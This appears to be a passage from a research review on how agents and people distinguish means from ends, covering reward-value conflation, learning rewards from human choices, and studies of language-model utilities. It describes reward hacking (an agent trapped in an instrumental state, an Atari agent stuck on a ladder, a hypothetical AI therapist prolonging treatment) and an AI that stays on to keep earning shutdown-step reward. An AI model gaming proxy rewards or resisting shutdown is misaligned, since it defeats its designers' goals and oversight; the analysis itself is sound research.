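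Rigoli also makes a more speculative suggestion about abstract ends. Someone whose family approves when she attends services, wears traditional clothes and obeys her parents might come to value each of these things. She might then infer that respect for tradition is what they have in common, and pursue it in situations her family never thought of. People can also adopt an end because they see someone else pursue it, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. This would be a more direct route to a new end than the one Aronowitz imagined for Zaid, who began by dividing up his choices as his brother did.

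### Rewards as distances

Rigoli starts from innate rewards and adds to them, but Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, question whether the world supplies rewards at all. A program that plays a video game receives its score through a special channel, while an animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield call this "the reward paradox".

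Their answer builds on older theories of hunger and thirst. An animal has a **setpoint**, or desired level, for each need, and an event's reward is how much closer it brings the animal to its setpoints. Suppose a rat is 2 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its straight-line distance from its setpoints is √(2² + 4²) = 4.47. One unit of water shortens this to √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, a reward of 0.87. One unit of food shortens it to √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, a reward of 0.35. The same food would be worth more to a hungrier rat, even if nothing outside the rat changed.

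This is one explanation of why eating until full devalues food. Juechems and Summerfield complain that research on devaluation has concentrated on how animals learn what leads to what, and has largely neglected how devaluation happens. But Balleine's full rats kept pressing for food until they had eaten some while full. If being close to the setpoint automatically lowered the value of food in the rats' plans, they should have pressed less from the start. They apparently had to learn how much good the food would do them in each state of hunger.

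Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to people. They think people form new setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and physical health. This would help explain why people work so hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward. The theory leaves open how such a setpoint relates to the reasons for adopting it. A woman who sets herself a savings target so that she can retire early may find each deposit rewarding. If she learns that she won't live to retire, the theory as it stands allows her either to drop the target or to go on saving.

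### People who can be told

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people by telling them that it has changed. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, people learned responses that prevented electric shocks to each wrist. The experimenters then unplugged one wrist's stimulator in front of them and said that this wrist would get no more shocks. Anyone who still responded to the signal for that wrist was acting out of habit. The experimenters tried to produce such habits in five experiments and failed each time. Laboratory training may be too short to create habits in people, or people may find it too easy to remember what they have just been told.

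In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 people chose a picture less often after the outcome it had led to was devalued, without seeing that outcome again. People from the same group also did a task that separates cached values from planning. In this task, a person chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other's. Suppose option 1 leads to stage X 70% of the time and option 2 does so 30% of the time. Someone picks option 2, reaches X and wins. A learner that only stores a value for each option will choose option 2 again. A planner will switch to option 1, because it is more likely to lead to X. The choices of 17 people showed signs of both cached values and planning. They tended to repeat a first choice after a win, but this tendency also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual second stage.

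A planner can adjust equally well to changed rewards and changed routes, while a learner using the successor representation adjusts immediately only to changed rewards. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared the two kinds of change. People learned routes through several states to a payment, then learned separately that either the payments or the later parts of the routes had changed. Their choices at the start of the route adjusted better to new payments than to new routes, as the successor representation predicts. But they also adjusted somewhat to new routes, so they must have done some planning or mental rehearsal as well.

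### A courier whose package moves

These experiments change the end or the route to it. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which people use a joystick to drive a truck on a screen to a package and then deliver the package to a house. Reaching the package is the subgoal, and the task changes the truck's distance from it while keeping the total distance to the house the same. In one version, the truck turns in a random direction after each movement, so covering distance takes effort.

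On some trials, the package jumps to a new place before the truck arrives. Suppose the truck and the house are 10 units apart:

| Package | Truck to package | Package to house | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| After one kind of jump | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| After another kind | 9 | 7 | 16 |

If the reward is −1 per unit of distance, the value of the whole job stays at −13 in the second row, so a learner without subtasks would have nothing to correct. But for a learner with a separate value for reaching the package, like Dietterich's taxi, that value would fall from −4 to −9. A **prediction error** is the difference between what a learner expected and what it now has reason to expect, so here the error is −5 for the subtask and zero for the whole job. Any jump might surprise people, so a fair comparison needs jumps that change neither distance, such as moving the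 package to its mirror image across the line from truck to house.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues found brain responses that fit an error for the subtask. A follow-up with 30 people aged 18 to 25, *Subgoal- and Goal-Related Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Ribas Fernandes and Shahnazian), linked both subgoal and goal errors to one region at the front of the brain. In 2013, Carlos Diuk and colleagues looked for both kinds of error at the same time, using a gambling game in which people learn about payoffs at two levels (called a hierarchical bandit task in *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning*). They reported separate errors for the two levels in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

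*Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* concludes that the brain can represent a complex task as several subtasks. The error doesn't show that people want to reach the package for its own sake. The taxi's pseudo-reward would produce the same error, though it only helped the taxi learn a subtask and didn't count towards the value of the whole trip.

Even an ordinary prediction error doesn't separate ends from means. The standard formula is

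error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an animal that expects a value of 2 sees an unexpected light. If the light yields no reward but leads to a state worth 10, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the light is itself a reward of 9 and nothing follows, the error is 9 + 0 − 2 = 7. A recording of this error would therefore not show whether the light was itself a reward or only led to a valuable state.

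A recent experiment shows how a neural response can develop at a signal that there is no reason to regard as an end. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals*) recorded from the midbrains of three pigeons as they learned that pecking after a green light brought a reward and that a red light brought nothing. On green-light trials, activity tied to the outcome was more prominent early in training, and the pattern of responses shifted as the birds learned. A learner that came to predict the reward from the green light would show such a shift whether or not it had begun to want the light.

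Choices would be better evidence that people value reaching the package for more than its contribution to the delivery. Given two delivery jobs with the same total distance, people who valued reaching the package early would reliably choose the one with the nearer package. They might still value this as a means, for example to spend less time worrying that the package will jump. A devaluation test would go further. When the truck is halfway to the package, the experimenter could announce that the customer has cancelled and that nobody will be paid for the delivery. A driver who wanted the package only in order to deliver it would then stop steering toward it.

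## A three-state problem: rewarding a means as an end

A driver who kept steering toward the package after the customer had cancelled would waste only a little effort. Marklund and colleagues, whose AI assistant had to work out why Alice chose vegetables, describe a problem in which treating a means as an end leads to the worst possible result. It has three states and two actions:

| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
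|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

M is a large number and ε (epsilon) is a small probability. "Terminal" here means that people want the state for its own sake. The process doesn't end there, because the agent always goes back to the common state and starts again.

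Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves waits in the common state for 100 steps on average, then spends one step in each of the other two. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

Suppose the agent learns from a **proxy reward**, a reward function that stands in for the one its designers intend. The proxy matches the intended reward in the common and terminal states. But the designers know that the instrumental state leads to the big reward, so they give it 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, always moving earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there, earning −1 per step under the intended reward.

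An agent that tossed a coin at every step would earn about 0.09 in true reward, so training on this proxy is much worse than not training. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally that the danger from a flawed objective comes from an agent's competence, and that random behaviour is safe under the conditions they study.

Such a small error does so much damage because the agent can spend all its time in the instrumental state but at most one step in 102 in the terminal state. The terminal reward of 20 therefore adds less than 0.2 to the average reward per step, while a reward in the instrumental state can add its full value. A proxy reward of 0.2 in the instrumental state, a hundredth of the terminal reward, would be enough to trap the agent.

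### Mixing reward with value

The designers gave a state reward for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues call this mistake **conflation** of reward and value, and define it with a formula in which r is the true reward, r̂ the proxy and V the value function of the best policy:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The weight β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. When β is 1, the proxy is the value function. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

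With average rewards, V measures how much more reward the agent can expect from a state than it would earn at the average rate. Only differences in V between states matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The best policy earns 0.186 per step on average, and starting in the instrumental state saves an average wait of 100 steps, so that state is worth 18.63. The terminal state is worth 19.81, because the agent has already taken the penalty of 1 and is one step further along.

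| β | Proxy reward, instrumental | Proxy reward, terminal | Proxy average if always moving | Best policy by the proxy | What it truly earns per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | Always move | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | Always move | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | Stay in the instrumental state | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | Stay in the instrumental state | −1 |

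The best policy changes abruptly when β reaches about 0.061, and the agent goes from losing nothing to losing everything.

By Theorem 1, no degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in every version of the problem. For any β above 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with conflation of at least β earns a true reward of −1 per step.

A rough calculation shows why. The instrumental state's value is close to M, so its proxy reward is about βM − 1. Always moving earns an average proxy reward of about εM, so staying looks better when β is greater than about ε + 1/M. This threshold is 0.06 in the example. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/10,000, it is 0.0011, so a proxy that is 99.8% true reward would still trap the agent. If M is 1,000 but the agent can leave the common state half the time, the threshold is 0.57, calculated with the exact formula because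 the rough one needs a small ε.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in any environment that has two kinds of states. Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they yield much less reward than the average.

One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to put off a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A proxy reward might give the program credit for each short abstention. The program gets no more reward from a patient once they are cured and leave, so it does best by asking for one-minute abstentions forever. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the program might then settle on another intermediate step.

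Marklund and colleagues also imagine people who want an AI system to shut down. If the proxy rewards each step towards shutting down, the system has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. It would keep running even though shutdown was the goal, whereas the usual argument is that a system would resist shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve its other goals.

### How choices turn value into reward

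Designers sometimes conflate a means with an end when they write a reward by hand, as with the bonus for entering a doorway. The same conflation can arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program then looks for a reward function under which the person's choices are likely.

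To do this, it needs a model of how people choose. The standard model gives each clip a score equal to its **partial return**, the total reward within the clip, and turns the scores into a probability:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Someone who wants only to win at chess will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, although taking a queen isn't winning. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore proposes scoring a clip instead by its **bootstrapped return**, which is the reward within the clip plus the value the person puts on its last state.

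Theorem 2 covers the case where people choose by bootstrapped return while the program assumes partial return. Each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others. With unlimited data, the reward the program learns equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. Since both clips start in the same state, the reward there cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. The program's model doesn't include those values, so the program records them as rewards. A program could come to mark "vaccinated" as rewarding for Miriam in the same way.

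Two comparisons are enough to produce this result in the three-state problem:

- Both clips start in the common state. One ends there and the other in the instrumental state. The values differ by 18.63, so the person practically always picks the clip that reaches the instrumental state.
- Both clips start in the instrumental state. One stays there and the other moves on to the terminal state. The values differ by 1.19, so the person picks moving on 77% of the time.

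The program estimates the three rewards to be 0, 18.63 and 19.81. With these rewards, which are the numbers in the last row of the table, the agent stays in the instrumental state. It learned to stay even though the person, when asked whether to stay there or move on, usually said to move on.

This result holds for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3). With ε at 1/100, M only has to be above about 1.01, so the terminal reward doesn't need to be large when conflation is complete.

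Having less than unlimited data would hardly help here. With finite data, a program couldn't tell a difference of 18.63 from one of 10, because the person would pick the same clip nearly every time in either case. But if it estimates the difference of 1.19 correctly, any estimate above 0.012 for the larger one is enough to trap the agent. Longer clips would contain more reward for the program to learn from. Marklund and colleagues say that it would then learn a blend of reward and value, which could still be enough to trap the agent.

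### Stuck on a ladder

The evidence from actual agents comes from Atari games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, one of their agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high while the agent climbs the ladder, as one would expect if people had preferred clips of it getting closer to the key. The agent can reach the top rung repeatedly but complete the level only once.

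In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward may have given credit for nearly catching the suspect. They consider this a separate problem from conflation.

The ladder fits the theory well but doesn't measure conflation. A learned reward can also be too high because the program saw few choices about similar situations, and the video can't show how much each cause contributed. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state problem, and Marklund and colleagues think a learned reward in a real setting is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem, a looser definition and experiments in realistic environments to future work.

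### Mistaking advantage for reward

A similar mistake can be nearly harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from another model of how people choose. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps. The agent walks towards its goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either, but most people would pick the clip where the agent walks towards the goal.

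Knox and colleagues explain such choices by **regret**, which is how much the agent's decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones. The agent that walked away has a regret of 4, because it took two steps and will need two more to get back. The agent that walked towards the goal has a regret of 0. In earlier work, the regret model fitted a set of real human choices better than partial return did.

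The regret of a single action, with the sign reversed, is its **advantage**. This is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. If people choose by regret and a program assumes partial return, the program learns the advantage and treats it as a reward. In the three-state problem, the two mistakes give the agent very different numbers:

| | True reward | Value as reward | Advantage as reward |
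|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Instrumental state, move | −1 | 18.63 | 0 |
| Instrumental state, stay | −1 | 18.63 | −1.19 |
| Terminal state | 20 | 19.81 | 0 |

An agent rewarded with value collects 18.63 every time it stays in the instrumental state, whereas an agent rewarded with advantage loses 1.19 each time and does best by always moving. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward never changes which policies are best. Doing so is equivalent to adding a bonus that cancels out, with the value function as the potential.

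So the two papers agree, because their programs assign rewards differently. The program in Theorem 2 can attach rewards only to states, so it can make moving on preferable only by giving the terminal state a higher reward than the instrumental one. A program that attaches rewards to actions can instead give a low reward to the action of staying.

The trap also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with value as its reward would move from the instrumental state to the terminal one if it compared only the learned rewards of the possible next states, because 19.81 is more than 18.63. It stays in the instrumental state only if it adds up the learned reward over many steps. This may partly explain why similar methods have worked well for chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training treats each reply as a separate problem and ignores later turns, so a chatbot gains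 nothing by putting off the end of a conversation to collect more reward.

In practice, a program learns the advantage only approximately, and Knox and colleagues found that the errors can matter. Adding the same number to every step doesn't affect a comparison between clips of equal length, so people's choices between them don't determine that number. If it makes the best actions worth 0.1 instead of 0, an agent may collect reward forever by going in a loop and never finish its task. If it makes every loop lose reward, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

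They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids with simulated choices. Each run compared an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether the best loop gained or lost reward correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to the best possible result.

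A partial fix is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, when every step has a reward of 0. These clips give the program a fixed point for comparison, and including them moved the learned advantage of the best actions closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn against assuming that partial return is safe, because a bias towards or away from finishing often remains.

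Marklund and Van Roy's reassuring result also requires people to understand the environment. They show that if people judge regret by mistaken beliefs about what leads to what, none of the three ways of learning from people's choices reliably recovers what they want. An agent might then carry out a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true.

### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the program learn two functions from the same choices, one for reward and one for value, and then train the agent on the reward alone. They prove that this recovers the person's goals under two conditions, even if the person is wrong about the environment. Some reward function must describe what the person wants in the long run, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

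One test of the program used two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knows that the walls are solid. The other thinks the robot can leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and so puts a high value on all the corners. The two make different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 choices, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Multiplying the values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, because value then influenced the choices more than reward did. This also makes the three-state problem hard, since the instrumental state has a true reward of −1 and a value of 18.63.

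Learning is faster if both clips end in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels out. Suppose one clip goes from the common state to the instrumental state and then to the terminal state, while another spends two steps in the instrumental state before the terminal one. The rewards before the last state total −1 for the first clip and −2 for the second. The person will tend to prefer the first, and the program can infer that the instrumental state is worse than the common one, which conflation had hidden.

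This method also works if people do choose by partial return, because the program can then learn a value of 0 for every state. But it assumes that the person and the program describe the situation the same way. Van Roy (2025) points out in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, that a person may have different states in mind from the agent's, and the program would then have to learn those as well.

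Recent work addresses the mismatch between people's choices and models of them in other ways. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model of choice that falls between partial return and regret, in which people also consider the value of the last state and action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies how to get people to choose the way a model assumes.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a faulty proxy and correct it. They train an agent on the proxy and ask people whether its behaviour is better or worse than a reference policy's. Then they adjust the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that people reject, and repeat. They compare whole runs instead of short clips, partly to avoid errors in the model of human choice. When a run reaches the end of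 a task, there is no later reward to anticipate.

On a set of tasks known for this kind of failure, their method needed far fewer choices than learning a reward from scratch. However, a program simulated those choices from the true total reward, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle people who mix reward and value. A direct test would need real people's choices in an environment with a known true reward and both properties that Marklund and colleagues describe. Researchers could then fit the reward with and without a separate value function and see whether only the agent trained without one got stuck.

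The three-state problem suggests that comparing long runs could work. Over 1,000 steps, staying in the instrumental state earns −1,000, while always moving earns about 186. The values of the final states differ by at most 20, so even a person who counted them in full would reject the run in which the agent stayed. But the program would have to show people runs of that length, because they could never see the difference in a clip of two or three steps.

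## Language models choosing between starting points and end points

The programs in the three-state problem used people's choices between pairs of clips to infer what those people wanted. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Utility Engineering*, having language models choose between pairs of written descriptions. One of their experiments tested whether a model values some situations because of what they lead to.

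### From choices to utilities

Each prompt described two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak versus a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the model which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, and counted the answers. "Prefers" here means only that a model picks one description more often than the other.

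The main set had 500 descriptions, which make 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them to fit each model's utilities. Since a model's answers vary, they gave each description a bell-shaped spread of utilities, with a mean μ (mu) and a variance σ² (sigma squared), instead of a single number. The model should choose x over y as often as a random draw from x's spread beats a random draw from y's:

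P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not the potential function from the doorway case. It maps a gap of 0 to a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 to 84% and a gap of 2 to 98%.

The fit has 1,000 adjustable numbers, so Mazeika and colleagues tested it on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferences correctly 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across 23 models, the predictions were generally more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

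### Bob and the promotion

For the experiment on means and ends, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. One of them is about an employee called Bob:

| | Promoted with a higher salary | Burns out and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard to get a promotion | 70% | 30% |
| Does not work for a promotion | 20% | 80% |

If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, their utilities should follow from those of the end states. Suppose only the end states have rewards. Ignoring discounting, the value of a starting state is then the average of the two rewards, weighted by its chances of leading to each end state. The **instrumentality loss** measures how far a model's four utilities are from the closest value function of this kind, where the end states' rewards can take any values. Mazeika and colleagues give no formula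 for it, so the example below uses the average size of the gaps between the utilities and that function's values.

It helps to plot each state's utility against the chance that Bob is promoted, which is 1 once he has been promoted and 0 once he has burnt out. Every value function of this kind is a straight line on that plot. Here are two invented sets of utilities, each with its best line:

| State | Chance of promotion | Model 1 | Best line | Model 2 | Best line |
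|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 1 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Works hard | 0.7 | 6 | 6.8 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Doesn't work for it | 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Burns out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Average gap | | | 0.6 | | 3.0 |

Both models prefer promotion to burnout, but the second would rather Bob didn't work for it.

The loss was lower in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.56), but those scores account for only about 31% of the variation in loss between models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models treat the starting states as means to an end. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and many versions of Llama and Qwen, all from 2024 or earlier.

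As a control, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the chances with unrealistic ones, for example by making hard work lower Bob's chance of promotion. The loss no longer fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation 0.13). They describe the losses as much higher than with realistic chances. But the ranges in the two charts overlap (roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for realistic chances and 0.15 to 0.5 for unrealistic ones), so any large difference must be mainly among the more capable models.

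### Other reasons for a good fit

Each process has two adjustable rewards to explain four utilities, or 40 rewards for 80 utilities in all, so the test depends on where the two starting states lie in relation to the end states. A model that gave all four states the same utility would have a loss of zero. The control partly addresses the concern that the good fits came only from having adjustable rewards. If they had, unrealistic probabilities should have worked about as well as realistic ones.

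A more serious problem is that "Bob works hard to get a promotion" sounds good and mentions the promotion. Suppose a model ignores consequences and rates sentences by tone, giving 10 to being promoted, 7 to working hard, 3 to not working for the promotion and 0 to burning out. Its average gap is 0.3, half that of Model 1. If more capable models rate tone more consistently, the loss will fall with capability even if none of them considers what hard work leads to.

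The control doesn't rule this out. Suppose the 70% and the 20% change places, while the utilities stay the same:

| | Average gap, realistic chances | Average gap, swapped chances |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Model 2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ratings by tone | 0.3 | 2.7 |

A model that rates tone thus produces the same pattern as one that reasons about consequences.

Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether the models saw the chances. If the models didn't see them, the control only compared the same utilities with a different line. If they did, the control is evidence against the conclusion. A model that valued hard work as a means should have valued it less after learning that hard work made promotion less likely, and the loss should have stayed low.

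A better test would tell the models the chances of each outcome and vary them while keeping the descriptions the same. If the chances of promotion were equal, a model whose preferences depend only on the end states should be indifferent between the starting states. If the chances were swapped, its preference should reverse, while a model that responds to the tone of the descriptions would still prefer hard work. The descriptions could also be neutral, such as Bob's application going to the north office or the south office.

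The loss can also be too strict. A model might dislike hard work in itself but value it as a way to get promoted. Its utilities would then fit badly because the value function gives the starting states no reward of their own. Adding those rewards would fix this but make the test uninformative, since four rewards can fit any four utilities exactly.

Another of the experiments comes closer to the missing test. The models compared gambles with stated chances, such as one with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes, and the correlation between this error and MMLU score was −0.87. Those models' choices respond to stated chances, so they might well pass the test with Bob.

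Mazeika and colleagues found a weaker trend for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. In Schwarz's terms, this value is derived but not instrumental, because a Democrat's victory isn't a means to any particular Democrat's victory.

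A model's utilities could also have come from human writing. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People presumably approve of hard work partly because of its results. A model that had learned their approval without their reasons would have something like a cached value for hard work.

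Mazeika and colleagues could also predict utilities from the activity inside larger models as the models processed each description. This shows that the models contain information about the utilities, but it doesn't show that they calculate the value of hard work from the value of promotion.

### Changing the question

Researchers disagree about how stable these preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with prompts in seven languages, with typos, with reworded questions and with different option labels. They also asked the questions after long software tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

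Models sometimes choose "A" whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose one option. Treating these answers as ties also improved their predictions for many models.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of two moral dilemmas, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two OpenAI reasoning models. The dilemmas are the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, and a related one on a footbridge. Changing the prompt, for instance by reversing the order, had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper argues that no wording is neutral, and that it is only a hypothesis that a model has a stable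 disposition to measure.

These results may be compatible, because most of Mazeika and colleagues' changes did not alter the question itself, which is ambiguous. A model asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer may compare two pieces of news instead of deciding which event should happen.

This matters most for their best-known result, the rates at which models trade lives. They calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, later used a similar method. In an informal rerun of the original code, GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life at about 12 American lives. When each option also included a statement that the people in the other option would die, the ratio fell to about 2, but the order of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same. A defender could reply that the longer wording describes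 different states of the world, so the utilities should change.

The instrumentality loss depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. Those distances are hard to measure when a model is very decisive. Whether the gap is 2 or 3, the model will usually give the same answer all 20 times, so that comparison alone can't distinguish the two gaps. Comparisons with descriptions whose utilities lie in between can help, but the results still depend on the wording.

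### Preferring and pursuing

The model's answer of "A" or "B" has no consequences for Bob or for the model. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over to open questions, but the models were still only stating a choice, not acting on it.

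In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose, and their choices were still systematic. All 20 had similar preferences, and they favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting when choosing among questions to answer. But each task immediately followed the choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would take a step solely to reach something it preferred later.

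Other researchers compare what models say they value with how they choose in particular situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) changes the context of a question, for instance by rewording a choice between medical treatments originally described by how many people would be saved. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. It compares values such as privacy and security using five wordings, with settings that remove nearly all random variation from a model's answers. The answers can still change with the wording.

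*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model treats its own work as a means. The model is asked to produce an open-ended piece of work and told that success will lead to a consequence it ranked either high or low in earlier choices. Judges then rate the quality of the work without knowing which consequence was used. If the measured utilities guided the model's effort, it should do better work for the consequences it prefers. As the title indicates, the preferences did not act as incentives.

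The model may fail in this way because it has no real preference between the consequences, or because it works as well as it can in either case. It may also doubt the promise that its essay will save a forest, in which case the promise gives it no reason to write a better one.

Mazeika and colleagues' method for changing a model's utilities could help separate these explanations. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it wasn't trained on. Researchers could use this method to make a model indifferent between Bob's promotion and his burnout, then see whether it still prefers him to work hard. They could also let the model decide how Bob spends his time in a simulated office, and tell it his chances of promotion. If it kept choosing hard work, promotion couldn't have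 been the reason.
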